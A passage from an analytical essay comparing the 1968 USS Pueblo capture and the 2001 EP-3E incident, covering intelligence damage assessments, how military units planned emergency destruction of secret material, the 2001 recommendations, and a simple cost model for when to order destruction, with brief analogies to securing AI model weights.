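Source code matters because an executable program is hard to alter. Chinese analysts could have repeated what the Americans did with the programs alone, but with the source code and teaching material they could also adapt the tools to signals the Americans had never included. The assessors rated the loss medium for this reason and because some of the tools targeted specific Chinese systems.

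They did not rate it high, because the tools would not help China break American ciphers or find weaknesses in its own. The software was also probably about four versions out of date, since it dated from early 1999 and NSA released a new version about every six months. But NSA's new versions did not disable the old one in China, just as releasing a new AI model does not disable copied weights of an earlier one.

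The mission did not need most of this. The assessors wrote that a simpler tool for quickly finding and identifying signals would have suited it better.

### What the shattered disks indicate

The assessors concluded that China had copied the disks of both computers and then destroyed them. The evidence that China destroyed them is good. The signal processor's disk had shattered inside an intact casing, a result that tests re-enacting the throws at Aberdeen had not reproduced. The analysis laptop's disks had also shattered, although its case showed no damage.

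A third computer, one of the radar group's laptops, fits the pattern. The crew hit it with an axe and left it on the plane. Searchers found its disk separately from the machine, and NSA's experts judged that the disk had probably survived the axe and that China had copied it before destroying it. An accident is a poor explanation for damage to disks from three computers, though it might explain one shattered disk inside an intact casing.

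The evidence for the copying is less direct, because a disk can be read without leaving a mark. The assessors inferred it from China's opportunity to copy the disks and from what else was missing. China had returned the signal processor without two special circuit boards that the processor needed to handle the air defence messages. Someone who wanted to run the software elsewhere would have kept those boards. China also seems unlikely to have destroyed intelligence disks without reading them first. The assessors did not explain why it shattered them, but it may have wanted to hide which files its technicians had opened.

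China also kept a tape of 45 minutes of Chinese naval communications, some enciphered and some not. The tape had locked inside its recorder when the crew cut the power, and the recorder came back empty. The assessors described the readable parts as "unenciphered", which more likely means that the Chinese sailors had spoken without encryption than that the Americans had decrypted them. If so, the tape showed whom the Americans were listening to, but not how they broke any cipher. Jason Healey, a former Air Force signals intelligence officer, told The Intercept that a tape with both encrypted and decrypted messages could hint at how the United States breaks Chinese ciphers.

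### Documents that showed what the United States knew

The assessors considered the lists of collection tasks the most damaging of the communications documents. The lists named Chinese military data links and microwave signals that the United States wanted to intercept, and gave their frequencies, data rates and antenna dish sizes. One task concerned an advanced communications system that China was still developing. This revealed to China that the United States had some means of learning about its systems before they entered service, and might lead China to tighten security in its defence industry.

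Other papers revealed that the United States could pick up signals from Chinese submarines, locate their source, and identify which submarine had sent them. Training notes described China's programme for launching ballistic missiles from submarines. China probably assumed that the United States knew about the programme, but probably did not assume that this knowledge came from intercepted signals.

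The radar material included a guide to the characteristics of most known radars, a database that matched precise radar timings to individual Chinese ships, and a manual listing what American analysts still did not understand about foreign radars. China could use the manual to design deceptions that exploited those gaps. Whitfield Diffie, a pioneer of modern cryptography, told the journalist Seymour Hersh that he thought China would want to know what the United States was looking for and what it could intercept that China could not. His remark is reprinted in *PRC island province of Hainan* (2022).

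Documents and software on the plane also identified several dozen people who had not been aboard, all employees of NSA or of the Navy's intelligence station at Misawa. Some of their names were in the source code of the analysis tools. NSA's security office contacted them all because the exposure could limit their future travel and assignments.

China apparently learned little from the crew. The assessors found that no one had revealed any secrets about codes or interception. The Chinese interrogators mainly sought admissions of guilt for the collision and did not challenge even implausible answers, whereas the Pueblo's technicians had faced experts who checked their answers against captured manuals.

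The material the crew threw into the sea was probably safe too. The objects were small and scattered over a wide area, and the assessors saw no sign of a Chinese search. They admitted that China might be able to search unnoticed, since the United States had few means of watching the area.

### Designing for loss and assuming no loss

The assessors attributed the difference between the two outcomes to the planners' opposite assumptions about capture. Communications security planners combined control of the equipment, encryption of the messages and careful management of the keys, so that losing any one of these would do limited harm. Signals intelligence planners, following a "no compromise" principle, assumed that nothing would be lost and had no fallback if something was.

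This assumption also affected what went aboard, because people who did not expect to lose a computer had little reason to ask what a captor would find on it. The portable computers held files from earlier missions, files loaded by mistake, and probably recoverable traces of deleted files. In most cases, neither the crew nor the ground staff knew what was on the disks. The cipher machines had flown without their maintenance manuals, because the rules controlled the manuals separately and the mission did not need them. The analysis laptop, however, carried source code and tutorials, which were the equivalent of a maintenance manual.

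People were also careless with the keys. Besides the surplus future keys, the crew took several spare cipher machines and some key loading devices that it did not use. It carried paper tape instead of the newer electronic loaders, which can hold many keys and erase them quickly. The system could withstand these mistakes because the replacement of the keys would have made the future ones worthless even if the crew had thrown none out. Protecting the analysis laptop depended entirely on someone putting it through the hatch.

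The assessors' explanation is convincing, but it understates the difference between the codes and the software, because an analysis program has no daily setting to change. Encrypting the laptop's disks would have let the crew protect the software by erasing the key, but no amount of planning would have let NSA make a readable copy useless once China had it.

NSA was also judging its own work, as it had after the Pueblo, because it had designed the ciphers it assessed so favorably. The facts about the keys support the low rating regardless of who made it. But the rating holds only if China had no other source of keys, and the Walker case had shown that a foreign government could buy them.

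### What China did with the material

By July 2001, the assessors had detected no change in the communications of China or any other country as a result of the loss. This is weak evidence that China learned little, because only three months had passed and its armed forces rarely changed their procedures quickly. Their last nationwide change of call signs and frequencies, in the early 1980s, had taken two years. A captor might also keep its signals unchanged to hide what it knows or to feed the listeners false information. The assessors recommended watching for such deception.

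They did not expect major changes in any case, because refitting radars on all of China's aircraft, ships and coastal defences would be too expensive. If China only adjusted its radar signals, NSA expected to identify them again within days. If China changed call signs throughout its armed forces, NSA could take from several months to a few years to work out the new ones.

*The Online Threat*, Hersh's 2010 article in The New Yorker, gave a much more alarming account. It said the United States had not understood the full extent of the damage from the incident until late 2008. According to The Intercept's summary of the article, NSA then picked up a large number of Chinese transmissions containing intercepted American communications, including details of planned naval movements. American officials believed China had deliberately let them see these to show that it could read their messages.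 Hersh did not explain why anyone connected the transmissions to the EP-3E.

What is known about the plane does not easily explain how China could have read messages sent in 2008, because the keys aboard in 2001 could not open them. China would have needed a continuing supply of keys, or a flaw in the ciphers that its engineers had found by studying the captured machines. It could also have learned of naval movements without breaking any cipher, for example from an agent or by hacking a computer network.

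Hersh emphasized the software. He described an operating system supplied by NSA, with 30 to 50 million lines of code. Federal News Network's *should we be worried about a cyber war* (2010) quotes him as writing that mastering it would give China a "road map" for decryption. He also reported that the Navy's experts doubted China could reverse-engineer a system that large. The assessors had concluded that none of the captured signal processing software would help China against American ciphers. They did not describe a system like Hersh's, though they might not have known everything that was aboard. China had the source code for the analysis tools, so the experts' doubts about reverse-engineering do not apply to them.

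Eric McVadon, a retired rear admiral and one of Hersh's named sources, had attended meetings about the intelligence loss and called it "grim". This shows that some officials took the loss more seriously than the ratings suggest. But McVadon's details fit the other evidence poorly. He said the crew had erased the hard drive but that nobody "took a hammer" to it, whereas the crew had attacked several computers with an axe and left the most important laptop unerased. Hersh also reported that the electronics had recently been upgraded, but Osborn told The Intercept that the upgrade was still two weeks away and that much of the equipment was old and worked badly. Osborn had reason to play down the loss, but the assessors also called the communications receivers antiquated.

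Two specialists who commented on the leaked assessment in 2017 broadly agreed with its ratings. Healey doubted that China had learned much new about the planes' intelligence collection. Jeffrey Richelson, who wrote several books on American intelligence, said the main concern was whether China changed its communications in the months after the assessment, and that nobody could judge this so soon after the loss. The assessors had written much the same and expected that judgment to take several years. They left further study of the aircraft to the Naval Security Group, the Navy's signals intelligence organization. In 2017 NSA declined to comment on the losses.

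The public evidence supports some claims about Chinese exploitation much better than others:

| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese engineers examined the equipment | Tampering on the returned aircraft | Strong |
| China copied the disks of the two most sensitive computers | Shattered disks in sound casings, missing circuit boards, many weeks of access | Fairly strong, but inferred |
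| China read American messages from 31 March and 1 April | It kept some torn key tape | Possible, with no sign that it happened |
| China changed its communications because of what it learned | None by July 2001 | Unknown after that date |
| Material from the plane let China read American naval messages in 2008 | Hersh's account, which gives no reason for the connection | Weak |

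## What the US military changed after each capture

In 1969 and again in 2001, investigators told the US military to carry less secret material, keep better lists of it and practise destroying it. After the Pueblo, the best documented changes were to how much material ships carried and which ships carried it. There is much less evidence that anyone taught crews how to destroy it.

### The inquiries of 1969

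The Navy's court of inquiry sat in Coronado, California, from 20 January to 13 March 1969. The Navy compared it to a civilian grand jury, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, published by the State Department. All the recommendations reported in NSA's official history concern individual officers. The court recommended courts-martial for Commander Bucher and Lieutenant Harris, and letters of reprimand for Rear Admiral Johnson and Captain Gladding for failing to anticipate the emergency. Navy Secretary Chafee dismissed all the charges. He was probably right to spread the blame across every level of command, but blame shared that widely gives no particular person a reason to schedule a drill.

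A House Armed Services subcommittee chaired by Otis Pike examined the higher levels of command. It also investigated the loss of an EC-121, a Navy signals intelligence aircraft that North Korea shot down in April 1969, killing 31 men, according to Time. In its report of 28 July 1969, the subcommittee concluded that the military had too many layers of command to cope with an emergency, and that officials in Washington had neither delegated responsibility nor given clear guidelines. It proposed no solution because its inquiry had not been broad enough to find one.

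Pike gave an example in an NBC documentary that August. On 29 December 1967, NSA had sent the Joint Chiefs of Staff a message suggesting that the patrol was riskier than officially estimated. Pike said none of the Joint Chiefs received it. The commander of the Pacific Fleet saw it only after the capture and said it would not have changed his recommendation.

The US Intelligence Board, made up of the heads of the intelligence agencies, dealt more directly with what had gone wrong aboard the ship. In June 1969 its damage assessment group called for new procedures and regulations. The group was concerned about the amount of sensitive material in exposed places, the procedures for destroying it, and whether the people there were trained to endure captivity. But by 8 September, another of the board's groups had decided that the general guidance in the existing directive needed no change. People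 had not followed the directive strictly, so this group asked for tighter controls.

NSA also set up a study group on the Pueblo and the EC-121. At its first meeting, on 21 May, members raised the need for an inventory of what crews carried and "positive control" over it, according to NSA's *Lessons Learned* (1969). Although the group's task was to learn lessons, members also noted that it "cannot address 'what went wrong'".

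A week later, members were supposed to present papers on the problems. NSA's second *Lessons Learned* memorandum (1969) records that nobody did, mainly because the group lacked "a logical approach" to preparing them. According to NSA's *PUEBLO/EC-121 Lessons Learned Study Group* (1969), members still discussed the problems and traced some of the surplus material to NSA and the armed services' own cipher agencies, whose staff gave crews "nice-to-know" information during visits. Members also complained that offices made duplicate, unnecessary or politically motivated requests for intelligence. They wanted each office to justify what it asked a crew to collect. This would also have reduced the paper aboard, because each additional target is a reason to send the crew another manual.

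### What changed after the Pueblo

NSA began cutting back the documents before most of these inquiries had finished. On 7 February 1969 its deputy director, Louis Tordella, told the Pentagon's research office that the agency was reviewing inventories of signals intelligence documents on all mobile platforms. It wanted each ship to carry only what was essential to its mission.

In testimony on the loss, NSA's director said the Pueblo had carried so many documents because the agency supplied them for every aspect of a mission, even where there was only a slight possibility that the crew would need them. The ship could intercept Soviet telemetry (the measurements that a missile transmits in flight), and its orders included watching Soviet naval activity, which might involve cruise missiles, so it received documents on those subjects too. He said he had taken steps to end this practice and had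 drastically reduced the reference material that units held.

Carrying less secret material was a sensible place to start. NSA's *Report on the Assessment of Cryptographic Damage Resulting from the Loss* (1969) attributed part of the damage to surplus and expired cipher material, and suggested that without it the crew might have destroyed the rest more effectively. Leaving a document ashore also requires no skill or equipment during an attack.

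The U.S. Army Intelligence Center of Excellence's *USS Pueblo Captured (23 JAN 1968)* (2026) lists three immediate measures: limiting secret technical material to what the mission required, arming similar ships more heavily, and sending armed escorts on sensitive operations. The weapons and escorts made capture less likely, but would not have helped a crew that had already lost the fight. The article mentions no destruction devices or drills, but it is short and may leave some out.

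In late 1969, according to the same article, the Secretary of Defense directed the Navy to eliminate all its shipboard intelligence platforms. The order ended the use of slow, lightly armed ships like the Pueblo, but the Navy kept intercepting signals at sea. In 2001 it was still putting signals intelligence teams aboard ordinary warships and submarines and flying reconnaissance aircraft.

According to the foreword to Robert Newton's NSA monograph on the Pueblo, reprinted by the bookseller Blackwell's, "numerous beneficial changes" in policy and procedure followed the capture. The foreword gives more weight to the operation's hasty start and the unwillingness to question assumptions about it. Mobley (2015), in *Lessons from the Capture of the USS Pueblo and the Shootdown*, likewise finds that the two North Korean incidents shared faults in warning, analysis, planning and command. Better planning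 might have prevented the capture, which would have protected the ship's secrets better than any shredder. But the focus on planning may also have drawn attention away from the crew's equipment and training.

### How other units prepared for capture in 2001

After the EP-3E was captured, U.S. Navy and NSA assessors visited other American units that collected signals intelligence near potential enemies. The units differed most in how much secret material they carried and how quickly they could get rid of it.

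| Unit | What it carried | How it planned to destroy it |
|---|---|---|
| Army RC-7 aircraft | Material that the mission supervisor judged essential | Separate checklists for each operator and each version of the aircraft |
| Air Force RC-135 aircraft | Papers and computer disks, listed before and after each mission | Tear up papers and throw them out, zeroize cipher machines, overwrite disks |
| Navy surface ships | Material approved ashore, which the captain could reduce | Follow cards that set out the order of destruction |
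| Navy submarines | Less, because space was short | Shredders, axes and sledgehammers |
| Air Force special operations | Two laptops, a device for storing keys, one reference document | Zeroize, shoot or axe the disks, dissolve the document in water |
| Army special forces patrols | What five people could carry on their backs | Zeroize, then preferably burn with thermite grenades |
| Marine radio teams | Few keys and documents, usually one sheet of the most secret material | Zeroize, then burn equipment and vehicle with thermite grenades |

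The RC-7's crew had almost everything the EP-3E's crew had lacked. Each operator position had fixed destruction tasks, which the mission supervisor reviewed before every flight. Each operator reported finishing to the supervisor, who then told the pilots. With a rule requiring such reports, the EP-3E's crew might well have discovered the communications group's remaining material before leaving the plane.

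#### The RC-135 and the three-hour overwrite

The Air Force had 21 RC-135s, which flew missions much like the EP-3E's. Their crews divided emergency destruction into two phases. In the first, preliminary destruction, they destroyed whatever the mission did not need, such as backup disks, technical manuals and used tapes. They also tore papers into small pieces and put them in containers, ready to throw out.

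In the second phase, complete destruction, the airborne mission supervisor gave a software command that overwrote every disk loaded in a drive. Other crew members zeroized the cipher machines and threw the torn paper out of the safest window or hatch. The supervisor reported each completed step over the intercom.

Overwriting the disks took about three hours, and the Air Force wanted to reduce this to less than 30 minutes. If the EP-3E had carried the same system and someone had started it at about 01:10 GMT, the likely time of the order to destroy, it would have overwritten only about 28 percent of the data when the crew left 50 minutes later, assuming a steady rate. A system that met the 30-minute target would have finished by about 01:40, six minutes after the landing, provided that nobody cut the power.

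Overwriting disks is slow, but unlike destroying them with a hatchet, it continues while the crew does something else. The RC-135's procedure still left this slowest step until the second phase. That order makes sense if the crew may still need the data, since overwriting cannot be reversed. But a crew that works carefully through the first phase has less time left to overwrite the disks.

The Air Force's intelligence operators had reduced their secret paper and stored more on electronic media. This left the crew less paper to tear up, but it made overwriting the media, which was slow, more important.

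The crew's preparation was uneven too. Supervisors briefed the procedures before every mission, and the communications operators took a test on emergency procedures every six months. But nobody held destruction drills before take-off or in the air. The pilots, navigators and electronic warfare officers had no standard training in emergency destruction, although some could order it.

#### Cards aboard ships

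Emergency destruction on surface ships had three phases, called preliminary, precautionary and total destruction. The watch officer's desk held prepared cards for whoever was on duty when the order came. Each person then followed a list that put the most important items first. The custodian of the ship's cipher material had to review the cards periodically and check that the destruction tools were there and worked.

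The cards would have helped the untrained sailors at the Pueblo's safes, because a card shows what to destroy first even if the specialist is elsewhere. The assessors did not say whether the Navy introduced the cards because of the Pueblo.

In 2001, submarine crews still planned to rely on shredders, axes and sledgehammers, more than 30 years after NSA found that circuit boards withstand hammering well. Submarines carried less than surface ships, though, mainly because they had so little room.

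#### Teams that carried little

Air Force special operations crews included one specialist who used intercepted signals to warn them of threats. The specialist's only reference document was printed on paper that dissolves in water. Neither the document nor the laptops contained anything classified above Secret, although the work drew on more sensitive intelligence. In an emergency, the specialist would erase the cryptographic keys, clear the laptops, destroy their disks with a 9 mm pistol or an axe, and wet the paper.

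Army patrols and Marine radio teams preferred thermite, a mixture that burns hot enough to melt metal. If the Marines expected an imminent attack, they would burn all their secret equipment and the vehicle. This method suits people who can walk away from the fire, but a crew could hardly light thermite grenades in an aircraft it was still trying to fly.

These teams probably limited what they brought partly because of weight and space. A five-person patrol that carries its own equipment has good reason to leave a spare manual behind, and a submarine has no room for one. A large aircraft or ship does have room, so a spare manual will stay off it only if there is a rule against bringing one and someone enforces it.

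The assessors wrote that other platforms generally had procedures similar to the EP-3E's. They concluded that, if a destruction plan suited the material aboard, training and drills would decide whether it worked. The plan has to suit the material because practice could not have shortened a three-hour overwrite to 50 minutes.

### The recommendations of 2001

The U.S. Navy and NSA assessment ended with 62 recommendations. Those that bear on a future capture fall into six groups:

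| Aim | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Carry less | Take only what the mission needs, and only the keys for its dates and area. Remove source code and people's names |
| Know what is aboard | List every page and computer file, keep exact copies of all disks on the ground, and name people to check both before each flight |
| Destroy faster | Load keys electronically and leave paper tape at base. Provide shredders and other tools, mark where to strike each disk, and replace the signal processor's disk lock with a quick-release bolt |
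| Practise | Drill in flight with the entire crew, under time limits and during other emergencies |
| Keep communicating | Identify radios that the crew must not zeroize too early, improve the loudspeakers, and practise talking in helmets |
| Protect data without destroying it | Replace tape recorders with encrypted computer-based ones, and develop other safeguards with industry |

Several of these changes addressed specific failures. With a quick-release bolt, for example, someone could have pulled out the signal processor's locked disk and dropped it through the hatch. The squadron already had the newer electronic key loaders, but the crew had not brought them.

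An owner who keeps exact copies of onboard disks on the ground can determine what a captor has, though the copies don't prevent the loss. After the EP-3E landed, nobody knew for certain what was on its disks. The assessors had to rely on the crew's memories and the returned machines. With a copy, they could have settled the question within hours.

The assessors also criticized the damage assessment itself. It could not start until a team was in place, which took 26 days, and they recommended forming one within 48 hours. The crew's first debriefings lasted 42 hours instead of the recommended minimum of 72 because the authorities released everyone for Easter. The crew was then unavailable for more than 30 days, and their memories became less accurate. The assessors said this would have harmed their findings if China had not returned certain computers.

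Some of the advice could work against the rest. The assessors wanted crews to replace paper with electronic media, but the EP-3E's crew had failed to destroy most of its disks, and a disk can hold far more than a satchel of papers. The change improves security only if the crew can reliably erase the disk or has encrypted it. The assessors also wanted units to overwrite their software every year with the latest version. This would give NSA better control over what was in the field, but a captor would obtain newer software than the two-year-old tools on the EP-3E's analysis laptop.

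One recommendation was to require new procedures and training before a crew could bring aboard any equipment that its destruction plan did not cover. If the same rule applied to an onboard AI model, someone would have to decide before the first mission how to destroy or disable it.

The assessors wrote little about encryption. In their summary, they called it a promising way to make a captured laptop useless, and elsewhere they said the country needed to shift from destroying equipment to safeguarding information. But only one of their 62 recommendations, the one on recorders, mentioned encryption by name. In the final list, that recommendation reads "built-in equipment", apparently a copying error for "built-in encryption". Anyone assigning work from the list would have found no instruction to encrypt laptops, only a general request to develop safeguards.

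The assessors also could not find one method for destroying every kind of signals intelligence equipment. They noted that several intelligence organizations were developing encryption and rapid overwriting, and had already introduced them on a limited scale. They wanted these efforts combined into one programme and extended to aircraft, ships and other units at risk.

#### Who was to carry them out

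The assessors suggested an organization to act on each of the 62 recommendations. They suggested the reconnaissance units, alone or jointly with others, for 26 of them, including nearly all those on drills. The units were the natural choice because they trained the crews. But the EP-3E's squadron had already required drills and not held them, so another instruction might have achieved little without outside checks. The assessors did ask the senior commanders of the reconnaissance squadrons and the Navy's signals intelligence organization to review training regularly.

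By July 2001 the military had completed or begun some of the recommended work, but the list does not show which items. The assessors did describe an improvement at one NSA centre, where the agency had installed a system to record and replay a satellite voice network because watch officers had been unable to replay the crew's distress calls. This helps in a crisis but has nothing to do with destroying secrets. The last recommendation was to implement and track all the others, because the assessors feared that interest would fade as other demands took over.

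### The findings side by side

| Subject | Pueblo, findings of 1969 | EP-3E, findings of 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus material | Expired keys, four KG-14s without current keys, documents supplied just in case | Future keys, source code, notes on Russia, North Korea, India and the Persian Gulf |
| Inventory | NSA's study group saw a need for one, with "positive control" | Incomplete, and nobody had verified it |
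| Drills | The crew had never practised | One of 24 people had taken part in a drill in flight |
| Tools | Axes, sledgehammers, two slow shredders, a small incinerator | A dull hatchet and no shredder |
| Assigned roles | The plan gave nobody the safes with most of the keys | The plan assigned tasks, but nobody consulted it |
| Training for captivity | The intelligence board wanted it for people in exposed places | Optional for Navy aircrews. Nine of the 24, including the pilot in command, had none |
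| Guidance from above | No clear guidelines for emergencies | No instructions for a forced landing in China |
| Existing rules | Adequate in general, but not strictly followed | Adequate for handling secret material, but not fully followed. Inadequate for emergency destruction |

Some things had improved by 2001. The EP-3E carried no keys from months earlier, unlike the Pueblo, whose old keys exposed many past messages after its capture. The plane also carried no maintenance manuals for its cipher machines. Its crew could zeroize the machines and had a written emergency destruction plan with individual checklists.

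All but the last of these improvements concern communications security. Most of the repeated faults were in signals intelligence, which still had no fallback after a loss.

### Why the same faults returned

The 2001 assessors documented several causes of surplus secret material aboard, including crews studying during missions. Operators learned much of their job in the air, usually on the way to and from the area they were watching, and brought secret study guides with them. The Pueblo's men had likewise brought study material for promotion exams. Both crews had an ordinary, respectable reason to carry secrets that the mission did not require. A rule against surplus material does not remove that reason unless crews get time to study somewhere else.

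Another cause was that the rules required destruction without explaining how to do it. NSA's security directive allowed any method that made secret material unusable, but suggested none. A directive from the head of US intelligence required aircrews to destroy their most sensitive material immediately if they expected to land in unfriendly territory. It also required rehearsals, but did not make clear under what conditions. Various Navy directives required an emergency plan, but none explained how to carry out the destruction.

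The assessors also blamed "systemic complacency" in the organizations that supported the flights, which is fair but explains less than their point about resources. Drills in the air use flight hours, and bringing together people from two commands costs travel money, so commands that lacked both needed help from those who funded them.

Documents from 1969 show how lessons could have been lost much earlier. NSA's study group met without the papers it had asked for, and the intelligence board's group decided that the existing guidance was sufficient. On 26 February 1969, NSA's general counsel, Roy Banner, advised the Navy's legislative chief on what to tell Pike's subcommittee. According to NSA's history, he said the Navy should not admit that anyone was at fault, and should say it had made logical assumptions based on a long history of international law, which North Korea had not honoured.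 This was a reasonable defence of the decision to send the ship out alone, but it didn't explain why the crew had never practised destruction. An organization that follows such advice will find it harder to discuss that question openly.

The rest of the explanation is inference. An extra manual might help on every mission, but it can do harm only if someone captures the ship or aircraft. A drill takes time on every deployment, and most crews never benefit from it. A commander who judges by ordinary experience will therefore tend to allow the manual and skip the drill, without being unusually careless. By 2001, 33 years after the Pueblo's capture, few if any of the people making these choices would have experienced it directly.

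Records apparently did not preserve the lessons well. NSA had produced several detailed damage assessments in 1969, yet the 2001 team found no guidance on how to conduct one and recommended writing a manual. Secrecy may have contributed. Mobley notes that NSA released more than 200 documents on the Pueblo and the EC-121 only from 2010 onwards. But secrecy can't fully explain the problem, because EP-3E crews had clearance for very secret material and their commanders could have asked for the reports.

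The end of the intelligence-ship programme may also have scattered the people who knew most about the Pueblo's failures. But the aircraft squadrons had their own reminder of the danger in the EC-121, which North Korea had shot down. According to a reader's comment on Station HYPO, that plane belonged to VQ-1, the squadron that later operated the EP-3E. Because it was shot down, the squadrons could learn about escorts and warning from its loss, but little about destroying secrets before capture.

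The Army's RC-7 crews were better prepared in the same year, on missions that the assessors considered similarly dangerous, and forgetting over time does not explain the difference. It may have depended on which commanders checked. The RC-7's procedures may also have looked better than they were, because the assessors described them based on a visit and no enemy had tested them. Before April 2001, a visitor to VQ-1 could have read a plan with individual checklists and a rule requiring a drill on every deployment, and would have discovered the problem only by asking the crew when they had last held a drill.

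## When to order destruction if capture is uncertain

Even a well-drilled crew needs someone to order destruction before a captor can take the secret material, but an order given too early destroys things the crew may still need. Commander Bucher had to decide while the North Korean vessels around the Pueblo might only have been harassing him. Lieutenant Osborn knew soon after the collision that the EP-3E had to come down, but not at first whether it would come down in the sea or in China.

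### What Bucher knew

Bucher's superiors had told him to expect little danger. Prados and Cheevers (2014) write in *Spy Ship Pueblo* that every level of command rated the risk as low, up to the White House committee that controlled spy missions. But President Johnson approved only missions rated low-risk, so every ship that sailed had that rating, and a captain could learn little from it about how dangerous his own patrol was.

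Experience also suggested that the danger was small. The Pueblo's sister ship, Banner, had completed 16 patrols, and Soviet and Chinese harassment of it had never escalated, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Pueblo III (AGER-2)*. Cox (2018), in *The Seizure of USS Pueblo (AGER-2)*, notes that nobody had forcibly boarded a US Navy ship in peacetime since 1807.

Nobody had told Bucher or his crew that on 21 January North Korean commandos had tried to assassinate South Korea's president at his residence, the Blue House. Bucher (1989) later wrote that he firmly believed the raid had triggered the attack on his ship. He also learned only at the court of inquiry that an officer on the Pacific Fleet's Korean intelligence desk had objected to the mission as too risky, and that the officer's superiors had overruled him.

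The Naval History and Heritage Command gives these local times for 23 January:

| Time | What the North Koreans did | What Bucher did |
|---|---|---|
| 11:50 | A submarine chaser came into sight | Kept the crew below decks to hide their number |
| 12:20–12:27 | Three torpedo boats joined it, and it signalled that it would fire unless the Pueblo stopped | Checked his position and replied that he was in international waters |
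| By 13:00 | The vessels took up positions around the ship | Told the crew to prepare to destroy secret material |
| 13:00–13:27 | A torpedo boat carrying an armed boarding party backed towards the ship | Headed for the open sea |
| 13:27 | The submarine chaser opened fire | Ordered emergency destruction |
| 14:32 | The boarding began | The ship sent its last message |

Bucher wrote that when the boarding party approached, he still thought the North Koreans were bluffing. His orders were to find out how they would react to his ship without giving them an excuse to attack it, so threatening behaviour was partly what he had come to observe. He delayed sending the crew to general quarters, their battle stations, because that might have looked like a provocation. Cox points out that the destruction plan assumed the crew would be at general quarters, so the right men were not in the right places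 when the order to destroy came.

NSA and Bucher agree that he ordered destruction at the first salvo. A newspaper report of his testimony, in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, seems to put the order earlier, before he tried to get away. The report probably refers to his order to prepare for destruction.

### How others judged the delay

Time's *The Pueblo* described Bucher's "rather slow realization that the North Koreans meant business." The court of inquiry wanted to try him on charges that included failing to complete the destruction and failing to organize and train his crew for it. None of the charges Cox lists explicitly mentions giving the order too late, although the charge of failing to take "immediate and aggressive protective measures" might cover it. The court initially split three to two in favor of the courts-martial, but the two dissenters later agreed to them. Admiral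 Hyland, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, objected most strongly to Bucher's decision not to fight.

According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the Navy had repeatedly assured Bucher that an attack was highly unlikely. His defenders emphasize these assurances, which explain why he thought the North Koreans were bluffing. But a captain who thinks an enemy is bluffing can still start destroying papers in case he is wrong.

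The court believed that the crew could have destroyed all the secret documents in the time left after the order if men below decks had been organized to fill the weighted bags and throw them overboard. But the water was so shallow that the North Koreans might still have recovered the documents.

Destroying the papers aboard was much slower. The incinerator burned about 25 pounds an hour and the two shredders together took two reams an hour, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command. The crew's own pace suggests that complete destruction of the documents would have taken 40 to 200 minutes, with a middle estimate of 85. Counting back from the boarding at 14:32 gives the latest time for the order:

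| Time needed | Latest order | What was happening then |
|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 13:52 | The shooting had started 25 minutes earlier |
| 85 minutes | 13:07 | The ship was surrounded, and the crew was preparing |
| 200 minutes | 11:12 | No North Korean ship was in sight |

On the middle estimate, Bucher gave the order 20 minutes too late. The crew probably lost more than 20 minutes' worth of destruction, because they could have worked safely before 13:27, and gunfire later nearly stopped the burning of keys. On the longest estimate, no reasonable captain could have given the order in time, so the only remedy was to carry less.

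An early order also risked alerting the attackers, which Bucher's critics tend to overlook. NSA intercepted North Korean radio traffic showing that the attackers could see men burning things and throwing them overboard. If they had seen this at 12:30, it would have undermined the ship's cover as an ocean research vessel and might have encouraged them to board quickly. Shredding below decks carried less of this risk.

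### The EP-3E squadron's 6,000-foot rule

According to the U.S. Navy and NSA assessors, the EP-3E squadron's emergency plan required destruction before a landing in hostile territory or a ditching in water less than 6,000 feet (about 1,800 metres) deep. In deeper water, the crew was to let everything sink with the aircraft.

The rule treats deep water as a substitute for destruction. Its standard is cautious, since the Pueblo's men had hoped to drop their bags in 100 fathoms, a tenth of the depth the rule requires. The rule lets a crew put on life jackets instead of throwing out papers. But people can apply it only if they know where the aircraft will come down, and the EP-3E's communications evaluator did not know.

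Osborn ordered destruction before he had chosen an airfield, without waiting for the rule to apply. This was the right decision because landing at a Chinese airfield was already a serious possibility, and the crew could still throw things into the sea while the plane was in the air.

The crew had no written guidance for a forced landing in China, not even a prepared statement. Under a US-Russian agreement, it did have guidance for Russia, including radio frequencies, standard phrases and a Russian-language checklist. The assessors recommended detailed instructions for every country within range of the flight.

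### How likely does capture have to be?

Suppose that needless destruction costs C, and that destroying a secret before capture avoids a loss of L. If p is the probability of capture, a crew that waits has an expected loss of p × L. A crew that destroys the secret has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, because the destruction is needless only if no capture follows. It should destroy the secret when

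pL > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C / (C + L).

With C = 1 and L = 20, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8 percent. If the owner can reload the secret later, as with an encrypted AI model whose key the owner keeps, C might fall to 0.05 and the threshold to 0.25 percent. All these values are invented, but they show how far the threshold depends on what is at stake:

| Material | C | L | Threshold |
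|---|---|---|---|
| Expired keys that nobody needs | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| A secret that the owner can reload | 0.05 | 20 | 0.25% |
| A secret that the mission needs and cannot replace | 1 | 20 | 4.8% |
| A cipher machine that its designers expected to lose | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| A radio that the crew needs to call for help | 20 | 20 | 50% |

Any chance of capture justified destroying the Pueblo's expired keys, which means they should not have been aboard. The crew could wait longer to destroy the cipher machines, because NSA had planned for the possibility that the machines would be captured.

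A captain who correctly thinks a threat is probably a bluff can therefore still have good reason to start destroying papers. With a threshold of 4.8 percent, starting is the better choice even if 19 out of 20 such confrontations end harmlessly. By the time an armed boarding party was approaching, Bucher could hardly have put the chance of capture below one in 20. A false alarm would also have disrupted little of his mission, because the ship was due to leave the area four days later, on 27 January, and its superiors had other copies of most of the manuals.

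Headquarters can make this judgement easier by telling the captain what it knows. Suppose one such confrontation ends in capture for every 200 that do not. The threshold corresponds to odds of 1 to 20, so the captain needs evidence that is ten times as likely in a real attack as in harassment. If he knows about a raid like the one on the Blue House, and it raises the odds of capture fivefold, he starts from odds of 1 to 40 and needs evidence that is only twice as likely in a real attack. Bucher might have taken the signal at 12:27 more seriously if he had started from those odds.

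The formula's weakness is that nobody can measure L well. A commander cannot work it out during an attack, so the owner has to estimate it beforehand and mark each item accordingly.

### Slow destruction, quick erasure and the radio

The threshold assumes that destruction is instantaneous. When it is slow, a commander has to order it well before capture, while the evidence that capture will happen is still poor. But the crew can also stop a slow destruction partway. If burning a ship's papers takes 85 minutes and the attackers leave after ten, the crew has lost about an eighth of them, and the loss matters less if the crew started with papers it did not need.

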